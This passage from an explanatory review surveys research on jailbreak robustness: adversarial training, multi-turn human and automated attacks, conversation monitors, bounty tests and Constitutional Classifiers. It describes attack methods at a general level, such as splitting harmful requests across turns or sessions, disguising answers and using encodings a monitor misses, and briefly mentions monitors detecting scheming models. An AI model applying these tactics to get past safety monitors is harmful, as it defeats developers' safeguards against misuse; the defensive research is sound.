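Nasr and colleagues accept a limited version of this argument for filters. Adaptive attacks defeated all four filters they tested, but they still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers. They also warn that stronger attacks than today's are possible. On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An estimate based only on automated attacks could therefore overstate how hard a defence is to break.

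### Training data for unfamiliar attacks

Several studies from 2026 try to make training cover attacks that developers haven't seen. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from a strange pattern in earlier work, where an adversarially trained model may refuse an optimised string of tokens but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it.

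Their explanation separates errors near the training examples from errors far from them. Adversarial training searches thoroughly around each example, but it has relatively few examples, and ordinary language contains many harmful requests far from all of them. More search steps around the same examples can't fix this. An attacker can reword a request with almost no computation, so the training may have increased the computation required for an attack that nobody needs to use.

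Hu and colleagues generated more examples by working backwards from the opening of a harmful answer. They used a *diffusion language model*, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write prompts that would naturally lead to that opening. They produced 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request and kept the 16 of each type that worked best on the target model, for a total of 1,600. They then ran adversarial training on these prompts, altering the numbers that represent each token instead of searching for tokens.

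The paper reports much better robustness than earlier methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion. The tests went beyond rewording to include gradient search, rewriting by a second model and repeated sampling. But one of the test attacks generated prompts with the same diffusion method as the training data, so it shouldn't count as unfamiliar. The same judge selected the training prompts and scored the tests, so the models may have learned to avoid whatever that judge flags.

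Hu and colleagues also prove that the average risk on the generated prompts differs from the average risk on real ones by at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how different the generated prompts are from real ones. The proof supports generating realistic prompts, but it is weaker as a guarantee against attackers, because an average gives very little weight to prompts that people almost never write, and an attacker can look for exactly those.

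Adversarial training usually pushes the model towards a few fixed harmful answers, which makes the training examples too alike. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) instead looks for internal changes that shift the model's behaviour in many directions, without choosing a target answer. This produced more varied harmful behaviour to correct, and the trained models resisted jailbreaks better.

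More varied training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which read conversations and flag bad behaviour by another model. Adding more kinds of safety data reliably improved their detection of scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, but had little effect on detection of some other unfamiliar problems and made it worse for others.

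Sometimes a defence gains almost nothing from training on varied attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which of a model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) to adjust, and by how much. The model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.58% after training on three families of attack. Both versions had an over-refusal rate of about 10%. However, the result shows transfer between known families of attack, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong on known attacks.

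### What trick questions add to safety training

Wang and colleagues depart furthest from the usual approach because they used trick questions, almost none of which concern safety. A typical question asks whether staying up late makes your life longer by giving you more waking hours. During training, one copy of the model receives an explanation of the trick and guides another that doesn't.

The earlier result on WildJailbreak, the benchmark of disguised requests, came from one model. These are the rates of unsafe or controversial responses for all three that Wang and colleagues trained:

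| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

On this benchmark, the trick questions lowered the rate more than the small safety dataset did for every model. Across three benchmarks, adding them before safety training lowered the rate by a further 12 points on average, and it fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Refusals of harmless requests rose by one or two points. Wang and colleagues didn't run a control with the same amount of training on ordinary questions, so the training method may account for some of the gain.

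The benefit mostly disappears when the rest of the safety training is strong. Wang and colleagues also combined the questions with a more elaborate method, which rewards a model for safe answers and sound reasoning. The average rate fell from 17.40% to 15.05%, but the whole improvement came from the DeepSeek model. Averaged over the two Qwen models, the rate rose by 0.4 points. With one training run per setting, that rise and some of the smaller gains could easily be chance.

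Wang and colleagues also looked at the models' written reasoning on disguised requests. After safety training, models with and without the trick questions worked out what the user really wanted about equally often, which complicates the idea that trick questions teach models to see through disguises. But models that had trained on the trick questions were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before they began planning a harmful answer. Kanaan and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and action with false notices.

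The paper includes a theory of when such training should carry over to a new disguise. A disguise changes the surface of a request without changing its meaning. Let ρ be the size of that change inside the model and α the angle between it and the kinds of change that appeared in training. In simplified form, the disguise can shift the model's internal representation by at most

ρ × (*E* cos α + *L* sin α),

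where *E* falls as the model gets better at trick questions and *L* is its sensitivity to changes it has never practised on. If α is zero, training covers the disguise completely and more practice should help. As α approaches 90 degrees, the first term vanishes and practice on trick questions guarantees nothing, however much of it there is. Wang and colleagues didn't measure α for any real jailbreak, so a developer can't yet use the theory to predict which disguises the training covers.

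## Why do multi-turn attacks succeed where single prompts fail?

Most adversarial training uses attacks that fit in one prompt, but someone who wants harmful help from a chatbot can keep talking to it. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, asked experienced red-teamers to hold such conversations with models that had resisted most automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the conversations succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence.

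### Four defences against people

Each defence was a modified version of Llama 3 8B and was tested on the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Three were open models, and each used one of three methods: circuit breaking, latent adversarial training (which attacks the model's internal activations during training) or DERTA (which trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer). The fourth, CYGNET, is closed and also uses circuit breaking.

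| Defence | ASR, human conversations | ASR, six automated attacks combined | Difference | Average time of a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 51.7% | 8.3% | 43 points | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 65 points | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 20 points | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) | not comparable | 16.5 minutes |

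Scale AI released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each.

The human red-teamers had far more resources than the automated attacks. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages, and up to three people could try the same request independently. The automated attacks used their default settings and a single turn. Li and colleagues describe human red-teaming as orders of magnitude more costly and warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

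Other conditions favoured the automated attacks. Two of the six used the model's weights, which the red-teamers couldn't see, and the combined rate counts a request as a success if any of the six worked. A human success counted only if a second person and then GPT-4o agreed that the attack had worked, and GPT-4o rejected another 6% to 12% of them. The human advantage is therefore probably real, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of skill, conversation and a much larger budget.

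The red-teamers attacked only the defended models, so the study can't show how much the defenses lowered the attack success rate or multiplied the effort an attack takes. One red-teamer who knew the ordinary Llama 3 found the version with latent adversarial training only marginally harder to break. Another found it definitely harder to break than most models.

The results show that ranking defences by automated attacks can be misleading. The success rates of automated attacks against circuit breaking and latent adversarial training were within two points of each other, but people succeeded 24 points more often against latent adversarial training. A developer who saw only the automated results would have had no reason to expect this gap.

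Li and colleagues also tested *unlearning*, a post-training method meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Red-teamers without technical training in biosecurity spent 240 hours on 43 biology questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their own rate against any of the HarmBench defences. The model evidently still held some of the facts after unlearning, whereas a model pretrained on filtered text would have had none to recover.

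### Newer models, tested both ways

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates on 15 closed models. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. These results cover the model with the lowest single-turn rate and the eight models whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. The single-turn rates for Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite are calculated from the published differences.

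| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations than in single prompts. This is odd because a multi-turn attacker can open with the same prompt as a single-turn attacker and stop if it works, so on the same requests the multi-turn success rate should be at least as high. The two test sets must differ in difficulty or in how successes were counted. Cisco sorted the requests in each set into different categories, and chose some prompts because they had often succeeded before. The increase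 for Claude Opus 4.5 may also partly reflect these differences.

It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Conley and Chang describe a multi-turn attack as an attempt that can adapt over several turns, but they also count about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore range from close to 11%, if successes cluster in a few conversations, to as high as 54%, if no conversation has more than one.

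Attack success depended far more on the model than on the style of conversation. Averaged over all 15 models, success rates ranged only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each style, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

Academic results on older models show a smaller advantage for multi-turn attacks. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several published attacks on the same 200 requests and the same six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The best single-turn attack succeeded 43.8% of the time on average. Existing multi-turn attacks ranged from 26.7% to 53.4%, and the weakest of them did no better than the weakest single-turn attack (26.9%).

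Even the best multi-turn attack's ten-point lead depends on whether PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, counts as multi-turn. Guo and colleagues class it as multi-turn, but Li and colleagues class it as single-turn because the target sees only one prompt at a time. PAIR averaged 48.5%, so counting it as single-turn cuts the lead to five points. The attacks also had unequal budgets, but they were all tested on the same requests.

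### How much of it is just trying again?

About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations in Scale AI's study took more than one turn. That doesn't prove the conversation itself helped, because a second message may be another try after a refusal.

The formula for repeated attempts gives a rough estimate of how many single prompts would match the multi-turn success rate. If every request had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, about five prompts would raise the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.19% to 11.16%. GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning would also take five or six, Gemini 3 Pro about seven, and GPT-5.4 about ten. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true numbers would be higher. Still, conversations of five to ten messages could produce much of Cisco's gap even if context gave no special advantage, provided that Cisco counts each whole attempt,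 not each message, as an "attack".

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the budget directly in *MT-JailBench*. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with settings close to those in the original papers and up to 50 calls to the target, then with at most ten calls, no more than three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also checked the results when three different judges all had to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table shows averages over GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, calculated from their results.

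| Attack | Up to 50 calls | Up to 10 calls | Up to 10 calls, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 32.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 16.7% |

A smaller call budget lowered the success rate of three of the attacks by 20 points or more. These three switch strategy, start over or go back when a conversation stalls, so much of their success came from having many chances. Crescendo, which begins harmlessly and escalates step by step using the model's own replies, got no measurable benefit from forty extra calls.

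For some attacks, the choice of judge affected the success rate even more than the budget did. Foot-In-The-Door had the second-highest rate by its own judge but the second-lowest when all three judges had to agree. Conversations are hard to judge because a model may refuse the last request after giving part of the answer earlier. Requiring agreement probably also rejects some real successes, which would make the last column a cautious estimate.

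Zhang and colleagues didn't include a single-turn attack, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks would disappear with equal retries. A study would have to compare a rewriting attack with a conversation, using the same requests, attacking model, judge and number of calls to the target. Even Crescendo gets ten chances to succeed when it makes ten calls.

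Another experiment suggests that attackers can replace some of the planning by running the same approach repeatedly. X-Teaming prepares a list of different strategies and tries one in each run, while Crescendo follows one strategy and relies on randomness to vary the conversation. When the other parts of the attacks were held constant, Crescendo's prompts succeeded sooner, and the two eventually reached similar success rates.

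### Does the conversation itself help?

A conversation could help an attacker in two ways that retrying a single prompt can't. The attacker can split a harmful request across messages that each look harmless, so that no single message triggers a refusal. The model's earlier replies also become part of the text it reads, which can make a harmful continuation more likely.

The most direct test is to send the same content both in one message and in several. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did this with requests hidden in simple ciphers and found that a model could resist either layout and still fail on the other, so dividing the content doesn't always help the attacker. Uneven training data could explain this at least as well as an inherent advantage of multiple messages, since training may have covered refusals in some layouts and not in others.

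In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues reformat human multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts. When such a prompt works, the model's own earlier replies can't be the reason, because there are none. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes another attack that needs no prior conversation, in which the attacker fills a long prompt with made-up exchanges where an assistant complies.

The target model's real replies seem to give an attacker useful information. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one part of Crescendo at a time, changing how it writes its prompts lowered success the most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under strict judging, write each message after receiving the model's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason Crescendo and X-Teaming do better, though the methods differ in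 other ways too. Single-turn rewriting attacks also use the target's replies, so this advantage doesn't depend on keeping one conversation going.

Earlier replies can also work against the attacker. Scale AI's red-teamers reported that once models with circuit breaking or latent adversarial training had refused or produced gibberish, it was very hard to get them to cooperate again, and often required starting over or returning to an earlier point. DERTA was easier to persuade after a refusal, and attacks on it had the highest success rate of the four. CYGNET could also continue after a refusal, yet it did slightly better than latent adversarial training, so the ability to hold a refusal can't explain the whole ranking. The reports do suggest that holding refusals is an easy way to raise attacker effort, since every restart discards the earlier messages. However, the same red-teamers complained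 that these models refused harmless questions, and an honest user would have to restart too.

More turns don't always make an attack more effective. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model and scored how harmful the target's replies were at each turn. The score rose from 2.56 at the first turn to 3.49 at the third, then fell to 2.15 by the eighth. If each turn only repeated the same request, the score should stay about the same. But the attacker's early messages were designed to look harmless, so part of the rise comes from more harmful requests in later turns. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the attacker's training, since it had learned to succeed within the first few turns and couldn't plan further ahead.

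### Training on whole conversations

To explain their results, Li and colleagues suggested that models fail in conversations because refusal training often uses short, single-turn examples. If they are right, training on conversations should help.

Guo and colleagues tested multi-turn training on two seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Llama 2. An attacking model and the target held conversations of up to five turns, and both learned from the results over three rounds. Each round used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

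The difficulty is that a reply in the middle of a conversation may look harmless and still lead to a harmful answer two turns later. The method therefore judges each reply by how the conversation ends:

1. At a given turn, the target writes two alternative replies, *r* and *r*′.
2. The conversation continues from each of them to the last turn.
3. A reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness, giving *R* and *R*′.
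4. Training adjusts the target to reduce

[ (Δ(*r*) − Δ(*r*′)) / η − (*R* − *R*′) ]²,

where Δ is the logarithm of a reply's new probability divided by its old one, and η controls how far a round of training can move the model. The loss is zero when the change in the replies' relative probability matches the difference between their endings. A reply that leads to a better ending becomes more likely, even if the two replies looked equally safe at the time.

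These are the success rates before and after the three rounds of training:

| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the trained attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe, a fixed multi-turn benchmark | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails, single prompts | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| RedQueen, a multi-turn attack not used in training | 57.5% | 19.5% | n/a | n/a |
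| ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack not used in training | 43.5% | 12.5% | n/a | n/a |

For Zephyr, the protection gap was largest against the attacks that had worked best before training. It was 13 points on single prompts, 38 against RedQueen and 51 against the trained attacker. Higher starting success rates don't fully explain the difference, because training cut the success rate of single prompts roughly in half and that of the three adaptive or automated multi-turn attacks by about two-thirds. However, every conversation had a small, fixed budget, and the final attacker had trained only on earlier versions of the target, so one trained against the finished model might do better.

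The two attacks left out of training aren't completely new either. Guo and colleagues built their attacker from four known types of multi-turn attack, including one that splits a harmful aim into smaller questions. They describe ActorAttack as doing the same. The results show that protection carries over to new versions of familiar tactics, which is useful but easier than resisting a new tactic.

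Two other training methods help test whether multi-turn attacks succeed because safety training uses single-turn data. MART, which trains on single-turn attacks, lowered the trained attacker's success on Zephyr from 74.5% to 48.5%, about half the improvement from Guo and colleagues' method. On CoSafe, it gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement. HARM, whose attacker holds multi-turn conversations, did no better than MART on Zephyr. A lack of multi-turn data may therefore explain part of the weakness, but adding conversations alone doesn't fix it. How the training assigns credit to each reply also seems to matter, but the three methods differ in other ways too, and the trained attacker came from Guo and colleagues' method, which also produced the best defence.

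*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) supports the idea that safety training should include examples from the middle of a conversation. Its method identifies the intermediate turns that made successful attacks possible, then trains the model on safer replies to them and on refusals at the last turn. Leaving out the intermediate examples raised the success rates of both multi-turn and single-turn attacks, so a developer wouldn't have to choose between the two kinds of protection.

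Guo and colleagues' method cost little in general ability. Zephyr's score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations hardly changed, from 6.76 to 6.78, and its score on another test of helpfulness fell from 78.4 to 77.5. The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with truly harmful ones, Zephyr's over-refusal score improved from 0.283 to 0.231, but the paper's discussion reports a 5.62% rise in wrongful refusals. Compared with training on the last turn alone, the method used about 20% more tokens, because it has to generate the alternative endings. (The paper gives 17%, which is the increase as a share of the larger total.)

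### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A developer can also add a separate monitor to a deployed model without changing the model itself. A monitor that reads only the latest message will miss an aim that the attacker has spread over ten messages. Conversation-level monitors also read the earlier messages, and they differ mainly in when they act.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes TurnGate as looking for the earliest turn at which the conversation would give the user a harmful capability. According to *Cognitive Firewall*, TurnGate reads the history and the reply the model is about to give, and blocks the exchange at that turn. A correct block stops the harm before the user sees the reply. Blocking sooner leaves less evidence about what the user wants, but blocking later may let through the information that completes the harmful capability.

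Part of another monitor, described in *THRD* (2026), checks each reply after the user has received it and raises the risk score for the next turn if the reply could help with something harmful. This takes less computation than checking every draft, and it assumes that a single partial answer rarely completes an attack. Other parts of the system check the current message and the conversation so far, but if they let a complete harmful answer through, the later check happens too late to stop it.

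*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a monitor, trained on human-annotated conversations, that warns the model of hidden intentions instead of blocking it. The paper reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success rate across several models, while their general ability stayed about the same.

How well a monitor detects multi-turn attacks depends on how it combines its judgements of individual messages. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis showing that averaging the messages' risk isn't enough. One clearly harmful message among nine harmless ones has little effect on the average, and an attacker can easily add more harmless messages. Flagging a conversation whenever any message looks suspicious causes too many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, independently each time, it will flag about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations.

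*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) used 2,400 conversations, some from Scale AI's collection, to test detectors that had not been trained on multi-turn data. A combination of five small detectors missed only 5% of the malicious conversations when it scored each turn separately, but it wrongly flagged 89% of the harmless ones. When it read each conversation as a whole, it missed 11% and wrongly flagged 75%. ShieldGemma, an existing detector, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than three-quarters of the malicious conversations either way. None of these would be usable as the only check on a chatbot. Reading the whole conversation somewhat improved the combined detector's judgement, but more text alone doesn't make a detector trained only on single prompts good at monitoring conversations.

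An attacker can also split a harmful task across several conversations, so that a monitor that checks each one separately sees only harmless fragments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, classifies attacks by how they organise harmful intent and examines how much of the history a monitor must see to recognise it. Keeping a record of each user's risk would help unless the attacker also uses several accounts, but it would somewhat reduce privacy. The survey lists session-splitting attacks among the areas that most need standard datasets, so developers have little basis yet for estimating how much effort such an attack takes.

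## How long do deployed models withstand expert attackers?

Developers of the leading chatbots combine safety training with monitors, and several let outside experts attack these defenses. The experts often look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all harmful requests in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show why universal jailbreaks matter. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need help with most of them. Suppose that person gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, roughly the rate of the most successful tester in the study. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because an attack that works on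 one will probably work on the rest.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and the information they extracted was almost as accurate as that from a similar model with no safeguards. But some systems took much longer to break than others. In tests of biological misuse on two systems released six months apart, the first took an expert ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, which the institute describes as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

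However, the 40-fold figure compares the effort of reusing one jailbreak with the effort of discovering another. The expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the work of discovering it, while the second system required a new attack. The figure also doesn't isolate how much effort safety training adds for an attacker, because the systems could differ in many other ways.

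The comparison also rests on very few searches. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of searching, one search on each system puts the true ratio of average search times between 1/39 of the observed ratio and 39 times it, with 95% confidence. A measured 40-fold difference could then reflect anything from almost no change to a change of more than 1,500-fold. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since needing a new attack is also evidence of a stronger defence.

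How long a model withstands attack also depends on the testers' skill and access. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one. Companies also sometimes give testers information that ordinary users don't have. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic described its safeguards to the testers and told them which of their submitted answers had counted as successes. Both should shorten the search for a working attack.

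Testers also learn from attacking earlier models, so a new model can look weaker to them than it would to a newcomer. Developers learn from the same tests and block the attacks that worked. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders make progress. Seven hours of attack time in one year may therefore involve a different amount of skill and preparation than seven hours in the next.

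### Investment or capability?

Davies attributes the progress mainly to targeted investment by companies, and much less to models becoming more capable. The best evidence is that breaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the 30-fold difference.

Some of that difference may come from the subject. The UK AI Security Institute says that fields with few harmless uses are easier to defend without blocking legitimate users. It also notes that some monitors cover only one category of misuse, which would leave other categories with little protection besides the model's own refusals. Even within a category, it found that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

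Comparisons between models also support the investment explanation. The institute measured models' robustness using attacks on AI agents from a public competition, then compared it with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and Davies describes the trend as positive but small. By contrast, the time to a jailbreak ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours among the latest models from different companies.

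None of this evidence measures investment directly. The weak correlation with capability leaves room for other causes, and the competition data records the success of ready-made attacks, not the time an expert needs to break a model. But the institute helps test companies' defences and knows directly how they were built, and it says the gains followed new safety training, monitors and faster repairs. This makes its judgement more credible than if it rested on the correlation alone.

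More capability can even help the attacker. A capable model may be able to process a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't, so an attacker can use it to exchange messages with the model that the monitor misses. The institute's experts broke open-weight models, which anyone can run without a monitor, about as quickly as the least protected closed models.

### What Constitutional Classifiers do

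Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the safeguards that the institute links to this progress. They are separate models that check the text going into and coming out of a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues made the first version as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemistry, it permits explaining school-level chemistry and forbids explaining how to produce restricted chemicals on a larger scale.
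2. A language model with no safety training wrote requests and answers on all these subjects.
3. Software translated, reworded and disguised the examples, and another model generated new attacks.
4. They trained one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. The second gives the answer a new score after every token and stops it as soon as the score is too high.

The examples of permitted subjects are meant to reduce over-refusal. A developer can add a new subject by changing the constitution and generating more examples, without retraining the chatbot.

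To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part actively. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours testing, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but no report had more than five answers as detailed as the unprotected model's. Some apparent successes were weak because testers had reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or had got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

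One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak because of a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the output classifier. The mistake let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing a finished product can reveal weaknesses of this kind that testing the model alone would miss.

Anthropic paid testers about $95,000 in total, a modest rate of roughly $20 per estimated hour. It paid for an answer once it reached half the detail, so testers had little reason to improve an attack beyond that point.

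The prototype's main drawback was that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. But human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, while the improved version was tested on a fixed set of automatically assembled attacks. The early results therefore don't show that one system could both withstand human experts and be practical to use.

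### Cheaper classifiers and fewer successful attacks

Later tests came closer to showing this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an updated pair of input and output classifiers and three successors. Each refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Running costs are relative to the first system in the table.

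| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Running cost | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

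Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the older design, which took an average of 27 hours to find by their own estimates. Some attacks had split a harmful request among harmless text, or had made the answer look innocent when read without the request. The *exchange classifier* therefore reads the request and answer together. Testers found one universal jailbreak against it, which took 100 hours.

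These disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of GPQA's hardest questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49.0% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse advice. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone who keeps searching could find one that degrades the answers less.

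The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the older pair. The two-stage system reduces this by checking everything with a small classifier and sending only about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations at each token. The chatbot has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

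*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier),

where each *z* is the logarithm of the estimated odds that the exchange is harmful. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per thousand attempts, but these numbers are too uncertain to rank the successors. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.75 vulnerabilities, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the older pair's rate, they would produce an average of 3.7, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments for the two-stage system's test. The reduction in computation is much clearer than any gain in robustness over the exchange classifier.

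The method of counting hours also makes a large difference. Testers, including all those who failed, spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the final system, but the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. Comparing Anthropic's 1,736 hours with the UK institute's seven would make the final system look about 250 times as strong. Using the 30 hours instead is fairer and gives a ratio of about four, although this still compares an attack on more than five questions with a full universal jailbreak.

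A bounty programme may also miss the best attackers. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore covers only the programme's participants.

### How much of the protection was in the model?

A tester who fails to break a product usually can't tell whether safety training or a classifier was responsible. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by taking a random tenth of the queries from their bounty programme and running them on several versions of the system:

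| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these queries, safety training gave a protection gap of two points, and the classifiers added another 13.5 points. The comparison puts safety training at a disadvantage, though, because the testers had written their prompts for a product whose model was already trained to refuse, and many had made the questions sound harmless. The model therefore had little reason to refuse, which also explains why even the version with no safety training had an ASR of only 16%.

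Their automated test of the improved classifiers supports the same conclusion. They used only attacks that had worked on a model without safety training, so that model's attack success rate was close to 100% by design. Safety training reduced the rate to 86%, and adding the classifiers reduced it to below 5%. The attack set drew heavily on known jailbreaks, many of which people had developed specifically to get past trained refusals.

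The linear probe in Anthropic's later system counts as protection placed around the model, because it doesn't change the chatbot's answers or teach it to refuse. It is a slightly less clear case because it reads the chatbot's internal state.

### GPT-6 Astra without its outer safeguards

Newer results suggest that training can now do much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests the model, with production safeguards switched off, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other models had generated to jailbreak OpenAI's models. The table converts the published refusal rates into ASRs. GPT-6 Luna is a small, cheap model from the same family as Astra.

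| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% | 26.2% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% | 27.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Cyber | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

The table overstates the improvement because the older models' rates are high partly because the prompts were designed to beat them. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Even if all of Astra's failures came from that half, its ASR on those prompts would be 5.4% for high-risk biology and 17.0% for cyber. That is still a large improvement, though only against a static attack.

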